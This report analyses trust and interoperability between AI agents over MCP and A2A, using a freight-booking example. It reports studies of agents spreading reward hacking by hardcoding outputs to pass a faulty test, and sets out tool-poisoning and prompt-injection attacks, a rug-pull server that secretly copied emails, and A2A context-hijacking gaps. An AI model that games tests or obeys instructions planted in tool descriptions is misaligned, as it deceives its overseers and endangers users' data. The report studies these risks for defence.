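The baseline for the mixed team would be the average score of one strong team and two weak ones, or about 26%. The mixed team falls far short of that, even though every agent performs as well as before. A freight quote is less demanding because the two agents take turns and a capable one can correct the other.

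### One agent plans, another carries out the plan

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) used MCP-Atlas, the benchmark of tool use, to test pairs in which one model writes a plan and another carries it out. Mixed pairs had the best scores, but some did very badly. Claude Opus 4.6 passed these shares of the benchmark tasks with plans from four different models:

| Model that wrote the plan | Passed by Claude Opus 4.6 |
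| --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 79% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% |

MiniMax-M2.7 passed 80% with GPT-5.4's plans, so the plans weren't simply bad. Among the four models that served in both roles, mixed pairs averaged 67% and same-model pairs 66%, though results can differ greatly between particular pairs.

A company that builds both agents can test different combinations of models and keep the best one. A manufacturer whose agent works with a shipping firm's agent can't choose that firm's model and may not know when it changes, so the manufacturer has to repeat its tests regularly, not just after a known change.

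The maze and puzzle studies relayed messages as plain text rather than over A2A. ProtocolBench ran teams over A2A, but with the same model throughout. None of these studies measures whether A2A's features, such as the task state for requesting more input, help models cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### How cheating spreads

Agents that work together can also copy bad behavior from each other, such as reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how reward hacking spreads, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents.

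Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. Suppose a function should add two numbers, but the test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent submits correct code that fails the test, or reports the fault. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2, which the instructions forbade in every experiment.

In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label for whether the system had accepted it. These results come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

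| Situation | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record notes that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer judged the cheat, and almost always rejected it | 34% |

The label affects whether agents copy a cheat, which suggests that they treat acceptance as permission. But many agents copied rejected cheats too, probably partly because the record showed them how to pass the test.

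Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

Cheating could carry over from one problem to another. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

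In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread, and the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so the effect doesn't always carry over to another problem.

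No live team in these experiments mixed models. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the last three repeated the main conditions with other models. How far cheating spread depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results are a poor basis for ranking developers. A mixed team might limit the spread if some members refuse to cheat and warn the rest, but these experiments can't confirm that.

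A2A's opaque execution gives some protection against agents copying each other's workarounds, because the purchasing agent can't see how the shipping agent did its work. The risk is greater where companies share a workspace. For example, on a freight exchange where carriers' agents can read one another's accepted bids, one agent might get past an automatic price limit by moving the fuel surcharge into a "handling fee", and the others could copy it within the hour.

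### Putting shared meaning into the protocol

Yuan and colleagues rated 18 protocols and found little support for shared meaning. They also describe what such support would include. A request would state its goal and what counts as success, such as a total price in US dollars with the surcharge included. Published rules would define how to convert one side's terms into the other's, and an agent would have to ask for clarification when a conversion was ambiguous. Software would then check the result against the request and give reasons for any failure.

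This would catch many freight mistakes, but only after somebody had written the definitions, a step the older agent languages struggled with. Yuan and colleagues reply that leaving meaning out has a drawback too, because each developer then rebuilds it in prompts and adapters that nobody else can use. The instructions that Sun and colleagues tested are one such workaround, and they recovered over a third of the loss without any change to a protocol. That result weakens the case for waiting for a new standard.

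Commitments would be easier to standardise. An A2A extension for freight quotes could add a few fields:

```json
{
  "price_usd": 4180,
  "binding": true,
  "valid_until": "2026-12-19T17:00:00Z",
  "max_weight_kg": 12000
}
```

The purchasing agent's software can use these to check whether an order is still in time and within the weight limit, but making the shipping firm honour the price requires a contract.

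### Voting, dissent and escalation

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, imagine five agents that have to decide together whether a system's design meets compliance rules. They list six things a protocol would need for such group decisions: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a person, and an audit trail. In their example, an agent casts a sealed vote of −0.6 on a scale from opposition to support, the decision record preserves a minority view, and the question goes to a vice-president if the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6.

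They scored five protocols on the six points, for a maximum of 12. MCP and A2A got 1 each, and no protocol got more than 2. Some of the details are wrong or out of date:

- The paper dates Google's donation of A2A to 2026, but it took place in June 2025. The authors also find it telling that nobody had proposed a governance extension in "6+ months". By June 2026, A2A had been public for 14 months, which makes their point stronger.
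- It treats IBM's ACP as a separate protocol, although ACP merged into A2A in 2025.
- MCP got its one point partly because its sessions keep a record of the connection. The version of July 2026 removed sessions.
- It marks escalation to a person as absent from both main protocols. But A2A can pause a task until somebody approves it, and an MCP server can ask the user a question. Neither protocol specifies when a person must decide, so "partial" would be fairer by the paper's own definitions.

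The central finding survives these corrections, since neither MCP nor A2A has any message for voting or for recording dissent.

Agent protocols don't necessarily need built-in rules for activities such as voting or signing contracts. HTTP has no message for signing a contract, yet companies sign contracts over it using software built on top. Two firms that exchange freight quotes have no use for a vote, and five agents inside a bank may need rules that no other company wants. Kang and Diponegoro accept that developers can build such rules above the protocol, and that A2A's extensions could hold them, but they worry that every application will invent its own rules and that these won't work together. They cite an experiment in which published rules cut collusion between language models from 50% to 5.6%. That supports having rules, but it doesn't show whether they belong in the protocol. An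 optional A2A extension seems a reasonable compromise, because groups that need common rules can adopt it and everybody else can ignore it.

Vaid's results suggest that the content of the rules matters more than their location. A vote is most useful when the voters judge independently, but if 94% of agents copy an accepted cheat, a majority might also vote for it. Sealed ballots wouldn't help much if all the voters had read the same record.

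Keeping a record of dissent may not be enough either. When an honest agent's objection was in the shared record, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 when there was no objection. Warnings in the team's chat worked better, especially if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label yet, and 82% if the system had already accepted it. A useful rule would therefore be to collect objections before accepting anything.

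Escalation based on the agents' confidence has a similar weakness. The two agents that misread the date 03/04 would both be confident, so their average confidence would never fall below 0.6. A fixed limit, such as sending every booking above $10,000 to an employee, works even when neither agent notices a problem.

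## Can an agent trust the tool servers it connects to?

An agent can trust the tool servers it connects to only to a limited extent. The host copies every server's tool descriptions into the model's context, and MCP doesn't check that they are accurate or harmless. A careless or hostile server can therefore influence an agent before any tool runs.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* that a tool description both documents the tool and forms part of the model's prompt. A model may follow a strange instruction in the description that a person would probably ignore in a manual.

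Suppose the shipping firm's agent uses the firm's own rate server and a port operator's server for sailing schedules. The two servers can't see each other, but the model reads both sets of descriptions together. Text from the port operator's server can therefore change how the model uses the firm's booking tool. Four things can go wrong:

- Inaccurate description: the schedule tool's description gives sailing times as local time, but the tool returns them in UTC.
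- Instructions in a description: the schedule tool's description directs the model to do something that nobody at the firm requested.
- Instructions in a result: the description is fine, but somebody has written an instruction into a remark about one of the ships.
- Change after approval: the firm checks the server in March, and the server's developer alters it in June.

Prompt injection is an attack that places text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The text can be in a tool's description or in the results the tool returns. When it is in the description, researchers call the attack tool poisoning.

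### How bad are ordinary descriptions?

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers in August 2025 and found that 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six components: the tool's purpose, advice on when and how to use it, its limits, an explanation of its inputs, completeness, and examples. An average below 3 on any component counted as a flaw. For example, the description of an Airbnb search tool was flawed because it scored 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, an average of 2.7.

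This is a strict standard. The description of `get_freight_rate` earlier in the report states the currency, the unit of weight and the missing surcharge, but it would probably fail because it has no examples. Yet when the researchers removed the examples from improved descriptions, agents did not do significantly worse. More worryingly, 56% of the descriptions didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. Servers from large companies were no better than those from volunteers.

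A tool's description can also be clear but wrong. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code, using a collection of 10,831 servers from March 2025. They counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave an input the wrong meaning, 931 in which the code did something the description left out, and 572 in which the description promised something the code didn't do. They used GPT-4o mini to make the comparisons, so some of these cases may be the model's mistakes.

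Their most common flaw was a duplicate tool name, with 7,894 cases. This may matter less than it seems, because the agents in DynamicMCPBench almost never called the right tool on the wrong server.

### Do better descriptions help?

Hasan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the descriptions and then ran four models on the MCP-Universe benchmark:

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps, original | Steps, rewritten |
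| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. Results got worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area.

For the first three models, however, the "original" figures come from an earlier study by other researchers, and the new runs used a different web search server. Only Qwen3-Next ran with both sets of descriptions in the new study. It gained 5.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), and needed fewer steps. So there is reasonable evidence that better descriptions raise success, but only weak evidence that they make agents slower.

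Descriptions also affect which server an agent chooses. Wang, Li and colleagues took groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group. GPT-4o mini then chose that server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The researchers don't report how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, so the actual gain may be more or less than 52 percentage points.

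In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues found that some edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models picked it over its competitors. Honest and dishonest developers alike can use such edits to attract requests. The model can't see the code, so a port operator with an unreliable server and a flattering description may well get more requests than one with a better server.

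### Instructions in descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often tool poisoning works. The researchers took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and added a poisoned tool to the list the model reads. Each of the benchmark's 1,348 test cases includes an ordinary user request. An attack succeeded if the agent then called a legitimate tool to do something harmful, such as reading a private key, even if the poisoned tool never ran.

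Across 20 model settings, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective kind of attack changed one input of a call the user wanted, and it succeeded 46.7% of the time. In the freight example, the agent would send the correct quote, but to the wrong address.

Models rarely recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the hidden instruction.

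Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack, because they follow instructions better. Their results for Qwen3 support only part of this:

| Qwen3 model | Attack success with reasoning | Without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| 14B | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| 32B | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| 235B | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Turning on reasoning made every model much more vulnerable, but size had no consistent effect.

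### Attacks at other stages of a call

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested ten models against 12 types of attack, with 2,000 test cases in all. Five types use a single method, and the other seven combine methods, for example a tool with a misleading name that returns a false error. The tools really run, and for attacks that alter files the software checks whether the file has changed. On average, 40% of the attacks succeeded. The table shows four of the single methods and the average for all 12 types:

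| Model | Instruction in description | Result poses as the user | Result is a false error | Tool requests unneeded information | All 12 types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.3% | 1% | 99% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 47% | 66% | 94% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 66% | 85% | 93% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 8% | 19% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3% | 92% | 65% | 95% | 59% |
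| Average of all ten | 20% | 46% | 39% | 77% | 40% |

The high rates for unneeded information are less serious than they look, because in the paper's examples the tool requests the name of the agent's language model, which is hardly a secret. Without the three attack types that use this method, the overall average falls to about 35%.

In the remaining single method, a legitimate tool retrieves data that contain an instruction. The method worked 20% of the time on average, with rates from 0% for five models to 75% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, so each may be based on as few as 20 cases.

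A low attack rate can also mean that a model does little work of any kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 32% of the users' tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the two measures:

net resilient performance = tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate)

For GPT-5 this gives 0.84 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.53, the best score of the ten.

The two benchmarks give very different results for some models. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded against GPT-4o mini 62% of the time in MCPTox and 3% of the time in MSB. MSB adds an instruction unrelated to the user's request, while MCPTox ties its instruction to the request. A low attack success rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from a better-designed attack.

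### Results from 2026

*MCPTox* and *MSB* date from August and October 2025, and most of the models they tested are now old. The most recent results come from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, in 12 frameworks for building agents. The runs took place from 22 to 24 July 2026. Six of the frameworks had these results:

| Framework | Attack success |
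| --- | --- |
| AG2 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% |
| Haystack | 23.4% |
| Google ADK | 23.4% |
| Semantic Kernel | 23.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 24.1% |

Together, the attacks succeeded in 905 of 4,702 valid tests, or 19%. This is about half the average in *MCPTox*, but the attacks differ as well as the models, so it doesn't prove that models have improved.

AG2's low rate suggests that the code around the model can matter a great deal, but *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study in which this code explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results. AG2's rate alone is not enough reason for a developer to choose it for security, because an attack can also fail when an agent makes fewer tool calls.

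*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two generations of models on WebMCP, a related technology that lets web pages offer tools to agents. In five tests that relied on misleading descriptions, the average attack success rate fell from about 39% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in three of the five tests, but attacks succeeded 38% and 50% of the time in the other two. Two further tests exploited weaknesses in the protocol, and their success rates stayed at 94% and 100%, because a better model can't fix the software that controls which tools it sees.

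Complete applications are vulnerable too. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested 17 types of attack on platforms from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor. Some attacks succeeded against each of the four parts of the system it targeted, but results for hostile servers varied considerably between platforms.

### An email server that changed after approval

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that an MCP server named `postmark-mcp` was copying its users' emails. Agents used the server to send email through Postmark, an email delivery service with no connection to the server's developer. The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied every message to an address the developer controlled.

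This kind of change is called a rug pull. A company that had reviewed any earlier version would have found nothing wrong. The server added the extra recipient after the agent had made an ordinary call, so it didn't have to change the tool's description or fool the model.

### What each defence leaves open

User confirmation would not have stopped the Postmark copies, because an employee who approved an email would have seen the right recipient and text. Confirmation is more useful when a hidden instruction makes the agent itself change an input, provided that the host shows all the inputs and the employee reads them. Many people will stop reading after approving fifty correct bookings.

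Pinning a version means installing one particular release and not updating it automatically. A firm that had pinned an earlier version of `postmark-mcp` would have been safe, but it would also have missed any security fixes. Pinning works only for software the firm runs itself. A port operator can change a remote server at any time without changing its address. The host can keep a fingerprint of the approved descriptions and ask for a new review when they change, but this won't detect a change in the code behind them. Most of these alerts would also be false alarms, because honest developers often revise their tools.

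Registries help a firm find servers and can check who published them. A registry that verifies publishers could have shown that `postmark-mcp` didn't come from Postmark. But as Wang, Li and colleagues note, anyone can publish an MCP server, and a verified publisher can still write a bad description or lose control of an account.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. This is probably the most dependable defence against tool poisoning, because the attacks in *MCPTox* cause harm through legitimate tools. If the agent that prepares quotes can't read private files, a hidden instruction to read them will fail whether or not the model follows it. But the agent still has to send quotes, so an attacker could change the price or the recipient.

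Filters look for suspicious text or calls. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest removing commands from tool descriptions before the model reads them. This conflicts with the advice of Hasan and colleagues, who count missing usage instructions as a flaw. A filter can't easily tell whether "Use this tool before booking" is helpful advice or part of an attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that uses a small language model to detect risky tool calls. Average attack success fell from 40% to 29%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 57% to 49%. GPT-5's combined score was worse with the filter than without it.

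### What a login proves

Authorisation settles which clients may use a server and what they may do there. When the shipping agent connects to the port operator's server, its client sends an employee to a login server. After the login, the client receives a one-time code and exchanges it for a token, which it attaches to later requests. Anthropic lists stronger authorisation among the main changes in MCP version 2026-07-28. Three parts of the system deal with mistaken identity:

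- Issuer validation: this is the comparison of login-server addresses that MCP's conformance suite tests. Without it, a hostile server could trick the client into sending it a code from somebody else's login server.
- Credentials bound to their issuer: the client uses the credentials it got from one login server only with that login server. If the port operator switches to a new one, the client has to register again.
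- Client metadata documents: the client identifies itself with a web address, where the login server finds a JSON document with the client's name and the addresses that may receive its login replies. This avoids separate registration with every login server, but anyone with a website can publish such a document.

The Agentic AI Foundation warns that teams can no longer rely on a session to carry a user's permissions from one request to the next, because sessions have been removed.

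None of these checks examines the content of a result. The shipping agent can log in to the port operator's genuine server with a valid token, pass every authorisation check, and still receive a schedule in which a shipowner has hidden an instruction.

The firm can reduce this risk by limiting what reaches the model. Its software could extract the ship's name, the port and the sailing date, check their formats, and discard the free-text remarks, leaving much less text that could carry an instruction. The date could still be wrong, so the firm should compare it with the carrier's own timetable before booking an urgent shipment.

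## Can an agent trust another company's agent?

An agent can usually establish which company runs another agent. A2A is much less help in finding out whether that agent is competent, whether it may act for somebody else, and whether it did the work properly. The manufacturer has to settle each of these points separately:

| Question | Freight example | What A2A provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity: is this the agent it claims to be? | Does it belong to the shipping firm? | Web certificates and, optionally, a signed Agent Card |
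| Ability: can it do what it claims? | Can it arrange freight to Chicago? | A description that the firm writes itself |
| Authority: for whom does it act? | May it have customs papers filed for the manufacturer? | The identity of the direct caller only |
| Performance: did it do the work as asked? | Did the right papers go in? | The remote agent's own status report |

### What a signed Agent Card proves

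The purchasing agent gets the shipping agent's address and login method from its card. Somebody who alters or replaces the card can send requests to another host, remove a login requirement or add skills that the real agent lacks, as AG2's *Card Signing* points out. A signature makes such changes detectable. The shipping firm's software creates one in four steps:

1. It removes the `signatures` field and certain default values from the card.
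2. It writes the rest in a fixed form, with the labels in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces, so that any program starting from the same card arrives at the same text.
3. It signs this text and a short header with the firm's private key.
4. It adds the header and the signature to the card.

Once decoded, the header might look like this:

```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "JOSE",
  "kid": "key-1",
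  "jku": "https://shipping.example/keys.json"
}
```

Here `alg` is the signing method, `kid` identifies the key, and `jku` is the web address of the firm's public keys. The purchasing agent repeats the first two steps on the card it received, then checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed even one letter of the agent's address, the check fails.

A fraudster can write a false card, sign it with their own key and put that key's address under `jku`, and the signature will be valid. The manufacturer should therefore store the firm's key when it opens its account. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows this, but it also allows a client agent to fetch the key from the address in the card. As Ghumare explains, a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deal with the key's owner.

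Signing a card and checking the signature are both optional, and a firm that signs its card gains nothing if its customers never check. The signature also adds little when the purchasing agent downloads the card from the firm's own domain over HTTPS, because the web certificate already protects the download. The signature is more useful when the card comes from a catalogue.

A signature also doesn't make a card's contents safe or true. Ghumare mentions cards whose descriptions contain prompt injections aimed at the client agent's model, and the firm that wrote such a card can still sign it.

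### Eleven weaknesses in the specification

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in version 1.0.0 of the A2A protocol itself, not in any particular program. It assumes that everyone follows every "must" and "should" and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards, so an attack that still works doesn't depend on a bug in someone's implementation.

The system used language models to break the specification into 929 statements, with people checking the output between stages. Only 283 concerned states or changes of state, such as an A2A task going from working to completed. The system merged these into one map of 37 states and 76 transitions. Models then searched the map for transitions that lacked a necessary check. A further step tried to refute each suspected weakness by looking for a rule that would prevent it. One run cost about $41.

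The researchers ended up with 11 weaknesses:

| Stage | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- |
| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies its skills; the rules on which signing keys to trust have a gap |
| First message | A caller can enter another caller's context |
| Doing the work | A stream may continue after the caller loses access; pieces of an artifact lack an integrity check; conditions can change between a check and the action that relies on it; nobody verifies the web address for push notifications |
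| Pauses | A permission can grow beyond its purpose; identity disappears along a delegation chain; agents can wait for one another in a circle; a pause has no time limit |

The paper reports a precision of 73.3%. The search produced 17 candidates, and the automatic check rejected one of them. Three of the authors then reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found that existing rules already prevented 4, and discarded 1 as a duplicate:

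precision = 11 / (11 + 4) ≈ 73.3%

The 73.3% figure measures how often the system was right before people corrected it, not the chance that a published weakness is real. The reviewers were judging their own system, and outsiders might have confirmed more or fewer weaknesses.

The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that the system found. With a precision of 73.3%, that score implies a recall of 100%. That recall can only apply to the candidates on the list, since nobody knows how many weaknesses the search missed.

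For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map. It proposed nine attacks in two runs. Existing rules prevented most of them, and none passed the check.

Lotfi and colleagues also built formal models of three findings, which a computer could search exhaustively within set limits. Each model contained a successful attack that disappeared when they added their proposed fix. They left attacks on running agents to future work, so the study doesn't show how many deployed agents are vulnerable.

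### Entering another customer's conversation

One of the three findings concerns the context identifier, which links related A2A tasks. Version 1.0.0 ties each task to the caller that created it, but has no such rule for contexts. Suppose a rival manufacturer also has an account with the shipping firm and learns that the first manufacturer's context is `ctx-19`. The rival logs in with its own account and sends a new request with that identifier. If the shipping agent checks only that the identifier exists, it may use the first manufacturer's history to answer and reveal the route or the price.

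The rival could also corrupt the conversation, for example by writing that each crate now weighs 2,000 kg. The next quote for eight crates would then be for 16,000 kg instead of 12,000 kg.

This finding is more debatable than the paper suggests. The specification requires an authorisation check on every request and applies its access rules to "tasks and other resources". A strict reader could conclude that a compliant server must already keep the rival out. However, the rules don't state who owns a context, so a developer could easily protect the tasks and forget the conversation around them. The attacker also needs a valid identifier, which is hard to guess if the server makes it long and random.

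The shipping firm can fix this without waiting for a new version of A2A. Its server can record who created each context and refuse everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it. Ghumare adds that the server should give the same error for a task that doesn't exist as for one the caller isn't allowed to see. Otherwise a stranger could guess identifiers and learn which ones are real.

### Skills that nobody has checked

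In A2A, an agent's card lists whatever skills its developer chooses to claim. A fraudulent firm could publish a properly signed card offering customs clearance, receive a shipment's invoices and product details, copy them, and return fake clearance documents. None of this would break the protocol's rules, and each A2A task would end as `COMPLETED`.

The manufacturer could first test the agent on a shipment for which it already has the correct papers. This would catch an incompetent agent, but a dishonest one could do the test job well and then steal the data from the next one.

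Lotfi and colleagues propose third-party attestation, in which a trusted organisation would sign a statement linking a skill to a particular agent, its key and a period of validity. For example, a customs authority could confirm that a licensed broker runs the agent. The client agent would need the authority's key in advance, for the same reason that it shouldn't rely on a key address in the card.

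This seems practical for regulated work like customs, since somebody already issues the licences. It is harder to see who would certify that an agent gives good freight quotes. An attestation also describes the agent only as it was on the day of the assessment, and the firm may change its model a week later.

### Whose authority reaches the customs agent?

Suppose the shipping firm passes the customs work to a broker, whose agent comes from a third developer:

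1. The purchasing agent logs in to the shipping agent with the manufacturer's key and asks for delivery to Chicago, customs included.
2. The shipping agent logs in to the customs agent with the shipping firm's own key. It asks for an import declaration in the manufacturer's name.
3. The customs agent can verify that the request came from the shipping firm. It can't verify that the manufacturer agreed, because A2A has no standard field for the original party or its consent.
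4. The customs agent pauses the A2A task and asks for authorisation. The shipping agent pauses its own A2A task and passes the request back.
5. The purchasing agent receives a request that seems to come from the shipping agent. Nothing in A2A's standard fields identifies the customs agent or shows how many agents lie in between.

The shipping agent could write "the manufacturer has agreed" in its message, but a dishonest agent could write the same thing. The customs agent may therefore refuse a legitimate job if it is careful, or file papers that the manufacturer never wanted if it is not.

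Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, reduces the problem to a question about the request that finally reaches the other system: "whose token is it?" If it is the broker's token, the customs authority sees only the broker. Trent warns that this can create a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate access for somebody who lacks it.

Developers have run into the same gap in practice. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes an assistant at Eon, a cloud data company, where the definition of "active customer" can depend on who is asking. To pass on the user's identity, Eon wrote the user's name into the context identifier, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. This works because Eon runs the agents at both ends. Between companies, the shipping agent could write any name there.

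### Forwarding a credential or issuing a narrower one

The simplest solution is for the manufacturer to give the shipping agent a token for the manufacturer's account with the customs authority, and for the shipping agent to forward it. If the token is valid for 30 days and covers every kind of declaration, either agent could keep a copy and use it on day 29 to file a false declaration for another shipment.

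If credentials do travel through the chain, the specification recommends that only the agent that asked for them be able to use them. Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody can reliably follow this advice in a long chain, because the request doesn't identify the agent that asked.

The alternative is to issue a new, narrower credential for each hop. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a web standard from 2020, already provides a way to do this. The shipping agent presents its token to a login server and gets another one for use with the customs agent only. The new token might contain this:

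```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "manufacturer",
  "act": { "sub": "shipping-agent" },
  "aud": "https://customs-agent.example",
  "scope": "file-declaration",
  "shipment": "bkg_8f3a",
  "exp": 1796662800
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `iss` | The login server that issued and signed the token |
| `sub` | The party that gave the authority |
| `act` | The agent that acts for it |
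| `aud` | The only agent that should accept the token |
| `scope` | The permitted action |
| `shipment` | The shipment it covers (a field invented for this example) |
| `exp` | When it expires, here 17:00 UTC on 7 December 2026 |

The customs agent checks the login server's signature and can then see that the manufacturer authorised this declaration. It would exchange the token again before contacting the customs authority. The login server can also tie the token to a private key that only the shipping agent holds, so a thief who copies the token can't use it.

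| | Forwarded credential | New credential for each hop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the customs agent learns | That somebody has the manufacturer's token | Who gave the authority and who passed it on |
| What a dishonest agent can do with it | Anything the original token allows | Only the permitted action, for one shipment and a short time |
| What it requires | A way to pass on the token | A login server that every agent in the chain trusts |

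The narrower credential is safer, but companies can't simply turn it on, because the customs agent has to know the manufacturer's login server and trust it to represent the manufacturer (last row). That is manageable for a regular customer but much harder for 200 unfamiliar ones. Even with a narrow token, the shipping agent could still make mistakes within the token's limits, such as asking for the wrong declaration for the right shipment.

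AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) recommends matching permissions to individual tasks, because an agent with a broad credential "authenticates perfectly and can reach far past anything it needs". A2A tasks suit this approach, since each has an identifier and a metadata field that can hold extension data.

Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that its holder can show to anyone who trusts the issuer. *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol*, a proposal from the software company DSR Corporation, applies the OpenID standards for such credentials when an A2A task pauses for authorisation. The customs agent could then ask for a signed power of attorney, and the manufacturer could present one. Both agents would need to support the proposal.

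### Have the maintainers fixed these gaps?

Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they considered most severe, the unprotected contexts and the loss of identity, along with possible fixes. They write that A2A's steering committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but they don't say which fixes it accepted.

Version 1.0.1 probably didn't solve either problem. Kang and Diponegoro date it to May 2026, and the researchers were still discussing fixes when their paper appeared in September. The pause rules Ghumare describes limit how far an agent can extend a permission, but the customs agent can't use them to find out who gave that permission.

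It is unclear whether the version 1.1 release candidate closes any of the gaps. The Python SDK is numbered separately, so its version 1.1 is a different release. A2A Project's *a2aproject/a2a-python v1.0.0-alpha.1* (2026) lists SDK releases up to 1.1.2.

Standards bodies and maintainers are still working on the wider problem. A May 2026 draft from the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, lists identity verification and credential delegation among the requirements for agent protocols, though the draft may change or lapse. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published in August, includes agent identity in one of five priority areas for MCP. Many of the technical pieces, such as token exchange, have existed for years, but companies still haven't agreed on where to put them in an agent's messages or whose login servers to accept.

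### Decentralised identifiers and reputation

A decentralised identifier, which ANP uses, would let the customs agent recognise the manufacturer's key without a central login server. This helps when no provider serves all three companies. But a fraudster can create an identifier as easily as an honest firm, so the broker still needs evidence that the key belongs to the manufacturer, and a separate signed statement that the manufacturer wants the declaration.

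Reputation could help with agents that nobody has dealt with before. ERC-8004, a draft proposal from August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, describes three public registries:

- The identity registry lists agents' addresses and descriptions.
- The reputation registry stores signed scores, which the reviewer can later revoke.
- The validation registry stores the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

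The checks can use special hardware to confirm which program ran, a cryptographic proof to show that a model produced a given output, or other parties who repeat the work and lose a deposit if they cheat. They work best for calculations with a definite answer. They could confirm that the shipping agent multiplied eight crates by 1,500 kg correctly, but not that the castings weigh that much.

Reputation scores can be manipulated. The shipping firm could create 50 agents to praise its own agent, and the signature on each review would be genuine. Or an agent could earn a good reputation on small orders and then cheat on a large one. Public scores may also reveal who does business with whom, which many companies would rather keep private.

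The large platforms don't fill this gap yet. Kang and Diponegoro note that the agent registry in Amazon's AgentCore service offers search, access control and logs, but no scores for trust or past behaviour and no check of what an agent can do. A manufacturer with a few regular carriers would probably find its own records of past shipments more useful than a public score.

### Can anyone check the work afterwards?

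A2A recommends that agents keep audit trails for sensitive operations but doesn't prescribe a format. Its Traceability extension adds identifiers that let companies match their logs. Kang and Diponegoro point out that this doesn't reveal whether somebody has edited a log.

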